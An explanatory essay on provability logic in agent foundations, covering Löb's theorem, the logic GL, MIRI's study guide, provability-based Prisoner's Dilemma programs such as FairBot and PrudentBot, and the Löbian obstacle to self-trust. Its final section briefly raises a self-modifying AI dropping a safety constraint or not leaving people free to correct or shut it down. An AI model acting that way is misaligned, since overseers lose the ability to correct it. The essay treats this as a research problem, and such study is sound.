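# Is provability logic still worth learning for agent foundations?

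## What is provability logic, and why were newcomers told to learn it?

Provability logic is a branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It takes ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds one symbol, □, which means "there is a proof that". It grew out of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Researchers in several countries independently worked out its main results in the 1970s. The standard system is called GL, after Gödel and Löb.

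From about 2013 to 2016, researchers also used the logic in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, how they should reason and decide, and when people can trust them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published much of this work and told newcomers to learn the logic behind it. Much of the field has since turned to probability, learning theory and theories of abstraction, so someone entering it now may reasonably ask whether provability logic is still worth learning.

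Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as the study of a real phenomenon, agents, by almost exclusively mathematical methods, and finds it hard to see how experiments would help. The model is the theory of computation, where Alan Turing worked out what computing is before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. One reader replied that computation may be a lucky exception, since many intuitive ideas resist formal treatment, and that a theory of agency could be tested on humans and existing AI models. Altair also concedes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Students therefore have no settled mathematics to learn, and time spent on provability logic is partly a bet that proofs are a good model of how agents reason.

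### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

Provability logic centres on Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. PA's language refers directly only to numbers, not to formulas or proofs.

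Gödel got round this by giving every formula and every proof a number, much as a computer stores a document as a string of digits that could be read as one very large number. "p is the number of a correct proof of the formula with number x" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which a machine can check by calculation and PA can express. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of this gives the provability predicate, Prov(x). The box is shorthand for this predicate, so □φ is the arithmetical sentence Prov(⌜φ⌝), where ⌜φ⌝ is the number of φ. This sentence is a claim about numbers, like "there is a prime between 10 and 20".

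Beginners tend to confuse □φ with PA ⊢ φ, the statement that PA proves φ. People make that statement about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not be able to prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recalls in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* that he learned only through mathematical logic to distinguish a statement, its truth, its quotation, a proof of it, and a proof that the quoted statement has a proof.

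For the ordinary numbers, □φ is true exactly when PA proves φ, but PA cannot in general prove that □φ implies φ. This is because PA's axioms also hold of stranger structures, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In such a structure, an extra element can serve as p in the definition of Prov without encoding a real proof. *Löb, Gödel and vice versa* points out that PA cannot rule out these spurious proofs.

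### Löb's theorem

PA can still prove a good deal about the box. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays drew up a complicated set of conditions on the provability predicate in 1939, and Löb replaced them with three simpler ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. They are known as the derivability conditions, and they hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
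2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because a proof is finite, so PA can carry out the calculation that confirms it. The second holds because a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ. The third is the first condition stated as something PA itself can prove.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence that is equivalent, in PA, to its own *un*provability, and shown that PA does not prove it if PA is consistent. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Such a sentence could be true and provable or false and unprovable, and neither option looks contradictory.

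The answer follows from a more general result, Löb's theorem: **if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ**. Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition by construction, so PA proves it, and it is true.

The proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property C that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence B such that PA ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), so B is provably equivalent to the claim that B has property C. We use it to choose a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". We now assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

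1. PA ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by the first condition.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by the second condition.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by the second condition again.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by the third condition.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. PA ⊢ ψ, from line 7 and the choice of ψ.
9. PA ⊢ □ψ, by the first condition.
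10. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition does its work only at line 7. Everything before that holds for any φ whatever.

The theorem is surprising because □φ → φ looks so reasonable. Most mathematicians would readily grant that if PA proves a sentence, then the sentence is true. But PA can prove this about a given φ only if it already proves φ. For example, PA does not prove that if "2 + 2 = 5" has a proof in PA, then 2 + 2 = 5. If it did, it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

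That example is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction", which formalizes the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves ¬□⊥, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

### The logic GL

Löb also showed that PA can prove the theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The philosopher Timothy Smiley seems to have been the first to write this down as a general principle of modal logic, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that had nothing to do with arithmetic. With that principle as an axiom, the whole system fits in a few lines. Its formulas consist of letters p, q, … that stand for arbitrary sentences, the usual connectives, ⊥ and □. The axioms are:

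- every tautology of propositional logic;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A, known as Löb's axiom.

There are two rules. From A and A → B one may infer B, and from a theorem A one may infer □A.

The list omits the third derivability condition, □A → □□A, because it follows from the rest. Substituting A ∧ □A for A in Löb's axiom gives an implication whose left-hand side follows easily from □A. So □A implies □(A ∧ □A), which implies □□A.

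GL also lacks the principle □A → A. Logics of knowledge usually include it, since nobody can know something false, but adding it to GL would make GL inconsistent. Its instance □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥) by the second rule, then □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and then ⊥.

GL also has a simple interpretation using finite trees. Each point of a tree is labeled with the letters that are true there, and □A is true at a point when A is true at every point further up. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every point of every such labeled tree. One can therefore show that GL doesn't prove a formula by drawing a tree where the formula is false at some point. For example, □p ∨ □¬p is false at the root of a tree with two branches if p is true at the end of one branch and false at the end of the other. A computer can search for such trees up to a bounded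 size, so a program can decide, for any formula, whether GL proves it.

By the early 1970s, logicians knew that GL was sound, meaning that every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA whichever arithmetical sentences replace its letters. They did not know whether PA obeyed any general laws of the box beyond those GL proves. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved that there are none. By his arithmetical completeness theorem, GL proves every formula that is provable in PA under all such substitutions.

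If GL does not prove a formula, some tree refutes it. Solovay showed how to write arithmetical sentences that represent the points of that tree, which gives an instance of the formula that PA does not prove. For example, the small tree that refutes □p ∨ □¬p yields a sentence of arithmetic that PA can neither prove nor refute.

No program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it, but a program can use GL to decide this for PA's general statements about its own provability. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) calls the theorem a milestone for this reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, GL is the right logic for a great many theories of arithmetic, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them. Comparing reasoners that use different theories requires an extension of GL with more than one box.

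The theorem also makes GL easier to use in practice. *A primer on provability logic*, a post for researchers who were using GL to study agents, says readers need not memorise the axioms. It is enough to know that a formula holds in GL exactly when it can be shown to hold in PA for all substitutions.

### How the logic entered the training

In November 2014, MIRI (2014) announced a study guide by Nate Soares that replaced Louie Helm's earlier list of recommended courses. In the discussion under the forum version, *miri research guide* (2014), Soares explained that Helm had gathered subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while the new guide was deliberately limited to what a reader needed directly to follow MIRI's active research. Soares also wrote that studying the material and then attending workshops was perhaps the shortest path to being hired. For provability logic, the guide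 assigned the first five chapters of a textbook, with four more for enthusiastic readers.

One reader in that discussion, who was trying to build a general AI at home, called MIRI's work irrelevant to that effort and wanted a standard AI textbook among the basics. Soares replied that in 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess given unlimited computing time, and that describing it took no knowledge of the playing tricks of the day. He argued that research on safe AI was at the same early stage, and that researchers had to work out what they were asking for before they could ask for it efficiently. Another reader warned that if the idealised framework turned out to be the wrong one, years of work inside it could be wasted, and researchers who ignored practical AI might be the last to find out. Later versions of the guide added machine learning and AI to the basics.

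In the version on MIRI's site, an introduction to computability and logic is among the basics for every reader. More specialised logic is listed under two of the research topics, for different reasons. Provability logic is listed under decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Students needed it there because the researchers had written their results in it. In MIRI's models of several agents in one environment, each agent acted on what it could prove about the others, and Soares notes in *A Guide to MIRI's Research* that these models made heavy use of provability logic. The best known were modal agents, idealised programs that choose according to a formula of GL about what their opponent provably does.

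The guide lists first-order logic, the language in which PA is written, under "Vingean reflection", MIRI's name for reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. The writer Vernor Vinge had remarked that one cannot in general predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. An AI that designs a smarter successor therefore has to gain confidence in it by reasoning abstractly, without foreseeing its particular moves. Soares expected that this would almost certainly require reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to work out. "In lieu of a working theory of logical uncertainty", he wrote, reasoning about proofs was the best formalism available.

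A few months later, Patrick LaVictoire gave a more general reason in lecture notes meant to explain why so many MIRI papers cited Löb's theorem. In a passage that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, he wrote that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. He added that it is especially useful for proving things cleanly in model problems.

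Some of these reasons last longer than others. LaVictoire's would hold for as long as anyone studies programs that reason about themselves. The decision theory case for provability logic holds for as long as people work with models of that kind. The case for proofs under Vingean reflection was provisional from the start, because proofs were a substitute for a formal theory of logical uncertainty, which did not yet exist. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. How far logical induction fills the gap is a separate question, but the guide never covered the method and still describes the theory as missing.

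In March 2019, MIRI posted a notice at the top of the guide warning that it had received only light updates since 2015, and a second notice in June 2022 repeated the warning. Both direct newcomers to start elsewhere. The 2019 notice also includes advice from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems, which guarantee that a given operation leaves some object unchanged. These theorems include Gödel's diagonal lemma, which was part of the old curriculum, but they come from all over mathematics, and the advice does not single out provability logic.

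### Three depths of study

"Learning provability logic" can mean an afternoon's reading or several years of work, and it helps to separate three depths.

At the concept level, a person can state Löb's theorem, say what it rules out and recognise a situation where it applies. For example, suppose a designer wants a program that reasons in PA to start with a guarantee that, for every action, if PA proves the action safe then it is safe. A person at this level can explain what goes wrong if PA must prove that guarantee. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove it for a particular action only if PA already proves that action safe, so proving it for every action would mean proving every action safe, including the disastrous ones. This explanation requires knowing the theorem and clearly understanding the difference between □φ and φ, but not knowing the axioms of GL.

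Working command means being able to prove Löb's theorem, use the axioms and tree models of GL, and compute what modal agents do. The typical problem at this level is to find an equivalent of a self-referential sentence that doesn't refer to itself. Gödel's sentence, for example, is equivalent to its own unprovability, so it satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. The formula ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, satisfies the same equivalence without containing p. Checking this means showing that □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are equivalent. If □⊥ holds, then everything is provable, including ¬□⊥. Conversely, ¬□⊥ is just □⊥ → ⊥, so □¬□⊥ implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom. A theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 guarantees that such a formula exists, and is unique up to equivalence, whenever p occurs only inside boxes.

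Specialist depth means knowing the proofs of the completeness and fixed-point theorems, and the extensions of GL, well enough to add to them, as people still do. In November 2026, *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda) gave a new proof of Solovay's theorem. It treats the search for a proof as a game between a verifier, who tries to complete a proof, and a refuter, who tries to block it. If a formula has no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy in the shape of a finite tree. The new proof translates this tree into arithmetic, whereas Solovay started from a model and translated that. The method also works for ER, a logic with two boxes for which no class of tree-like models of the usual kind is adequate.

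One problem at this depth is whether GL is also the provability logic of IΔ₀+Ω₁, a theory of arithmetic too weak to prove that 2ˣ exists for every number x. GL is sound for this theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether it is also complete is an open question, with partial results from 1993, and the answer may depend on unsolved problems in computational complexity.

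## What did the logic show about programs that read one another?

The best-known use of provability logic in agent foundations is to explain how two programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player then gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of 2.

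If the game is played only once, neither player can punish a defection later. Anatol Rapoport still argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. The idea is that two people who reason alike about the same problem will reach the same answer, so they are choosing between getting 2 each and getting 1 each. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Many decision theorists reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

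A program can have better evidence about another program than a general similarity between them, because it can read the other's code before it moves. In the program version of the game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and outputs C or D. The study of such games is now called open-source game theory.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. He calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, so each player gets 2. If a player submits anything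 else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* traces games between programs that read one another back to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. CliqueBot is safe, but it cooperates with very few programs. Adding a comment to the code is enough to end the cooperation, as the online encyclopedia Arbital points out in its article *Modal combat*, even though comments don't affect what a program does. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but would have to work out in advance, by hand, which programs belong on it.

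Looser forms of text matching still turn up in practice. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubted that the rule quite made sense, but thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can do little computation. The rule is weak because a program can contain the string and defect anyway.

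If both programs take the more natural approach of running the other to see what it does, neither ever reaches a move, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues developed their alternative at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their programs try to prove what the opponent will do instead of running it. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Write X(Y) for the arithmetical sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot. Then, for every opponent X,

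FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, but this is harmless, because Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies sentences that refer to themselves.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, X is FB, and the definition becomes FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB). The sentence FB(FB) is therefore equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence. PA proves □FB(FB) → FB(FB), so by Löb's theorem PA proves FB(FB), and FairBot cooperates. This rules out mutual defection, even though the definition alone looks consistent with both outcomes. Someone at the concept level can follow this proof, since it only requires recognising the premise of Löb's theorem in FairBot's definition.

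CliqueBot also cooperates with its copies, so the more interesting case is two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B, by the two definitions.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
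5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. Writing such a derivation, rather than just following one, is an early exercise in learning to use the logic.

The result depends on which proofs the programs search for. Suppose a program defects if PA proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Against a copy of itself, it defects by the same argument, because its defection is equivalent to PA proving that it defects.

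Barasz and colleagues credit the FairBot result to Vladimir Slepnev. Slepnev's draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* describes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that it and its opponent will make the same move. This is close to Hofstadter's idea, but the program relies on a proof instead of a feeling of similarity.

FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent will cooperate, and if PA is sound (it proves only true sentences), the opponent will. Because of Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove this guarantee for every opponent.

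Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different theories, as long as both theories prove everything that some common theory proves, and that theory is strong enough for the derivation above. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent, and they still cooperate. But the second FairBot can be exploited. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The second FairBot's theory proves that this opponent will cooperate, so the FairBot cooperates, and the opponent defects.

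### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues treat this as a defect, because FairBot gives up a safe gain of 1. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, at a small risk of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. They argue that people tend to imagine CooperateBot as a trusting person, although almost anything that shows signs of goal-directed behaviour could take its place in some game. If the player cared about the other side's welfare, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

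Their second program, PrudentBot (PB), requires two proofs before it cooperates. One must show that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot, and the other that the opponent will defect against DefectBot (DB), a program that always defects. The second test screens out opponents that cooperate with everyone. As a formula of GL, the definition is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The prefix "¬□⊥ →" lets the second proof assume that PA is consistent. This amounts to searching for the proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

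PrudentBot needs the assumption that PA is consistent. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. Since DefectBot always defects, proving that it cooperates would amount to proving a contradiction, so FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove. A PrudentBot that used only PA could not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against its own copies, for the same reason.

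Even people who work with these programs can overlook the need for a consistency assumption. In the discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on FairBot-like programs, the tutorial's writer says they were surprised that proving FairBot defects against DefectBot required one. They then realized that the same problem seemed fatal to a variant of PrudentBot proposed earlier in the discussion. Another participant said they remembered the point only because their own attempts at PrudentBot kept differing from the published version. Getting PrudentBot's formula right takes a working command of the logic, even though a conceptual understanding is enough to explain what the program is for.

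Barasz and colleagues proved that a program needs something like the test against a third program to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Without such a test, the program's formula mentions only what the opponent does against the program itself. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the formula's inputs are equivalent for both opponents, and the program also cooperates with CooperateBot.

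### The fixed-point theorem

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's formula can refer to the opponent's behaviour only inside a box, and only to how the opponent acts against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it reacts to the opponent's source code, while a modal agent acts the same way against any two programs that provably behave alike.

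A match between two modal agents gives two equivalences, each expressing one program's move in terms of what is provable about the other's. Substituting one into the other leaves a single equivalence, p ↔ φ(p), where p is "X cooperates with Y" and occurs in φ only inside boxes. De Jongh and Sambin's fixed-point theorem shows that this equivalence has a solution that does not contain p and is unique up to equivalence. The theorem also covers several such equivalences at once.

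It matters as much that the solution is unique as that it exists. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had already looked for pairs of moves that fit both players' conditions, but in many interesting cases there are several such pairs, or none. The boxes prevent both problems. According to *A primer on provability logic*, uniqueness extends to all solutions in the language of arithmetic, including those that no formula of GL expresses. So any sentence that describes the behaviour of the real programs must be equivalent to H, and the two formulas determine a single outcome for the match.

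We can also find this outcome easily. H contains no letters, so its truth at a point of one of GL's trees depends only on how many steps one can climb from there, which means a single branch is enough. We can number the branch's points, or worlds, from the tip down, so that world 0 has nothing above it, world 1 has only world 0, and world 2 has worlds 0 and 1. Then □A is true at a world if A is true at every world with a smaller number.

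At world 0 there are no smaller numbers, so every formula that begins with a box is true there, including □⊥. This makes world 0 like the strange structures with spurious proofs that PA cannot rule out. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. Similarly, □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1, and ⊥ preceded by n boxes is true only at the first n worlds.

This pattern explains why the value that eventually holds is what the programs actually play. One of the oldest results in the subject, which Boolos (2010) calls the normal form theorem in *On GL*, implies that every formula without letters is equivalent to some combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not". If PA is sound, all of these are false of the ordinary numbers. Those in any given combination are also all false far enough along the chain, so from then on the combination has the same value there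 as in ordinary arithmetic. According to Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, the value settles no later than the world whose number equals the number of boxes in φ.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, which is true at world 0 and false from world 1 on. The table therefore reads C, D, D, D and so on, and FairBot actually defects.

### Two matches

Now let FairBot play PrudentBot. FairBot's move is given by FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB), and PrudentBot's by

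PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)).

The second part of PrudentBot's condition concerns FairBot's move against DefectBot, which is □⊥. Substituting this gives □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is true at every world because the formula inside the outer box is a tautology. The first part depends on FairBot's moves at earlier worlds.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
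| □FB(PB), PrudentBot's first test | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot's second test | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot's move against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot's move against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

At world 0, every boxed statement is true, so both programs cooperate. At world 1, each program's condition is true because both cooperate at world 0, so both cooperate again. The same step applies at every later world, so the programs actually cooperate.

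When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot (CB), CooperateBot passes the first test trivially because CB(PB) is true at every world. The second test is □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)). CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so ¬CB(DB) is false at every world, and the implication inside the box is true only at world 0, where ¬□⊥ is false.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot's move against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
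| PrudentBot's first test | true | true | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB) | true | false | false | false |
| PrudentBot's second test | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot's move | C | C | D | D |

At world 1, the second test checks only world 0, where the implication is true. At world 2 and every later world, it also checks world 1, where the implication is false, so the test fails. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3. The formula H for this match is □□⊥, the claim that PA proves its own inconsistency. That claim is false if PA is sound, but neither PA nor PA+1 can refute it. PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, proves that PrudentBot defects.

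The boxes remove the infinite regress. When programs simulate one another, each move depends on another move at the same stage, so the calculation has nowhere to begin. With boxes, a move at world n of the chain depends only on moves at worlds below n, and the move at world 0 can be calculated without any information about the opponent. The calculation therefore starts at world 0, and the number of boxes determines when it can stop.

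The method can also show that two programs written differently behave the same. Slepnev's program cooperates at a world if the two players' moves matched at all smaller-numbered worlds. It cooperates at world 0, so the moves match there only if the opponent cooperates too. The same reasoning applies at each later world, so Slepnev's program cooperates exactly when the opponent has cooperated at all smaller-numbered worlds, which is FairBot's rule. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* points out this equivalence.

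Two of the 2014 authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that computes the outcomes of such matches, and the team used it to check the paper's examples. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete in general, so no fast method is known for long formulas, but the formulas in these matches are short. People with a working command of GL can also fill in the tables by hand, without knowing how to prove the fixed-point theorem.

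### What the results leave open

Modal agents don't cooperate with every program that plays fair. One commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* considered a variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent will cooperate, so its formula has two boxes instead of FairBot's one. The variant is unexploitable and cooperates with its copies. But its move against DefectBot is □□⊥, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects there, and PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot cooperates with the variant and gets 2, while PrudentBot gets only 1, which refutes the claim in Arbital's article that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. PrudentBot could cooperate with this variant if it used PA+2 to check the variant's move against DefectBot, and Barasz and colleagues note that stronger theories let the program cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. However, each version uses one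 particular theory, and can still fail to cooperate with programs that have more boxes.

The definitions also assume an unlimited search for proofs. A program that checks possible proofs one by one never stops if there is no valid one to find, so it never defects. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating agents as formulas, which are true or false whether or not a computer could find out. They also describe a FairBot that stops after checking all proofs up to a fixed length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. Even the finite programs might need impractically long computations.

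The setup also makes the demanding assumption that each program is guaranteed to see the exact source code its opponent will run. Barasz and colleagues call this the most conspicuously artificial part of the setup. They ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They do not think the results carry over directly to people, who read each other's minds poorly, or even to governments and companies. They claim to have shown that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

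The theory also does not explain which program a player would choose. FairBot and PrudentBot form an equilibrium. Neither can be exploited, so a player facing either of them can get at most 2, which is what the pair already gets. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that this is even a strong equilibrium, meaning that the two players could not both gain by changing programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium. But two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since a player facing DefectBot can get at most 1. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that players can reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. So even if we know that players will be in some program equilibrium, we can predict little about what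 they will do.

Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best program. One is that for any two modal agents that do not always act alike, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues think programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally and regard PrudentBot as good enough for the opponents one might expect, but they had no elegant way to formalise that judgement. According to a later comment on Arbital's article, the evidence points away from any deeply useful form of optimality for these agents.

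WaitFairBot is another obstacle, and analyzing it takes much more than computing matches. It defects at a chosen number of worlds, starting at world 0, and then acts like FairBot. At those first worlds it looks just like DefectBot. If the wait is long enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will already be fixed on defecting, so it never reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues left the proof as an exercise because it had grown too long for their paper. It requires an induction over all modal agents and their formulas, which is close to specialist work.

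Mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for fair programs to aim at in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other games are harder. When both players benefit from several outcomes but prefer different ones, the analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn the game into a bargaining problem and give no way to solve it. When three players must divide a fixed prize by majority agreement or lose it, reading one another's code does not settle which majority should form. The 2014 paper lists both cases among its open problems. It also raises the question of what would happen if the programs reasoned with probabilities instead of proofs.

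## Why did work on self-trust move from proofs to probabilities?

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it also stops an agent that relies on proofs from trusting its own successor. MIRI researchers encountered this problem while studying self-modification. An AI that can rewrite its code or build another AI might drop a safety constraint its designers gave it. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so it repeats from one version to the next like a tile across a floor.

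*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines the problem in terms of trust, where one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a human and an AI. The definition therefore covers whether people have good reason to rely on an AI, and whether an AI will leave people free to correct it or shut it down.

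As Vinge's remark implies, an agent has to trust a smarter successor without foreseeing its moves. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, were in that position. According to the online article *Vingean reflection*, they had a well-founded but abstract belief that the computer was trying to win and searched effectively for ways to do so. Work on tiling applies this idea by requiring that an agent mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The agent may reason that "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe", but it may not assume it knows which b the successor will take.

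### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on the problem first, and refined their results at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft paper. Suppose that agent A takes an action b only if PA proves Safe(b), a sentence saying that b never leads to disaster. A is considering building a successor, B, that follows the same rule with the same theory. Building B is itself an action, so A needs a proof that building B never leads to disaster.

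1. PA ⊢ (B takes b) → □Safe(b), because A can read B's rule.
2. To approve B, A needs PA ⊢ (B takes b) → Safe(b), for every action b.
3. The natural way to get from line 1 to line 2 is to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if PA ⊢ Safe(b).

As with the designer's guarantee described earlier, A would first have to prove every action safe, so B's own reasoning would add nothing. A also can't prove that B never takes the dangerous actions. Using B's rule alone, A would have to prove ¬□Safe(b) for each dangerous b. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so any sentence of the form ¬□φ implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

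The same difficulty arises if A only wants to stay as it is. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. One workaround the paper proposes is to let the second agent prove theorems but never act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

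*A simple model of the loebstacle* reduces the problem to an infinite sequence of agents. Agent n can quit and get 0, explode and get −10, or continue, which earns 2⁻ⁿ and passes the game to the next agent. Continuing is best as long as no later agent explodes. Each agent goes through a list of possible utilities from the highest down, and takes the first action that PA proves is worth at least that much. Quitting is provably worth 0, so if 0 is on the next agent's list, that agent will explode only if PA proves the falsehood that exploding is worth 0 or more. To rule this out directly, an agent would have to prove that PA is consistent. If it finds no other argument for continuing, it quits.

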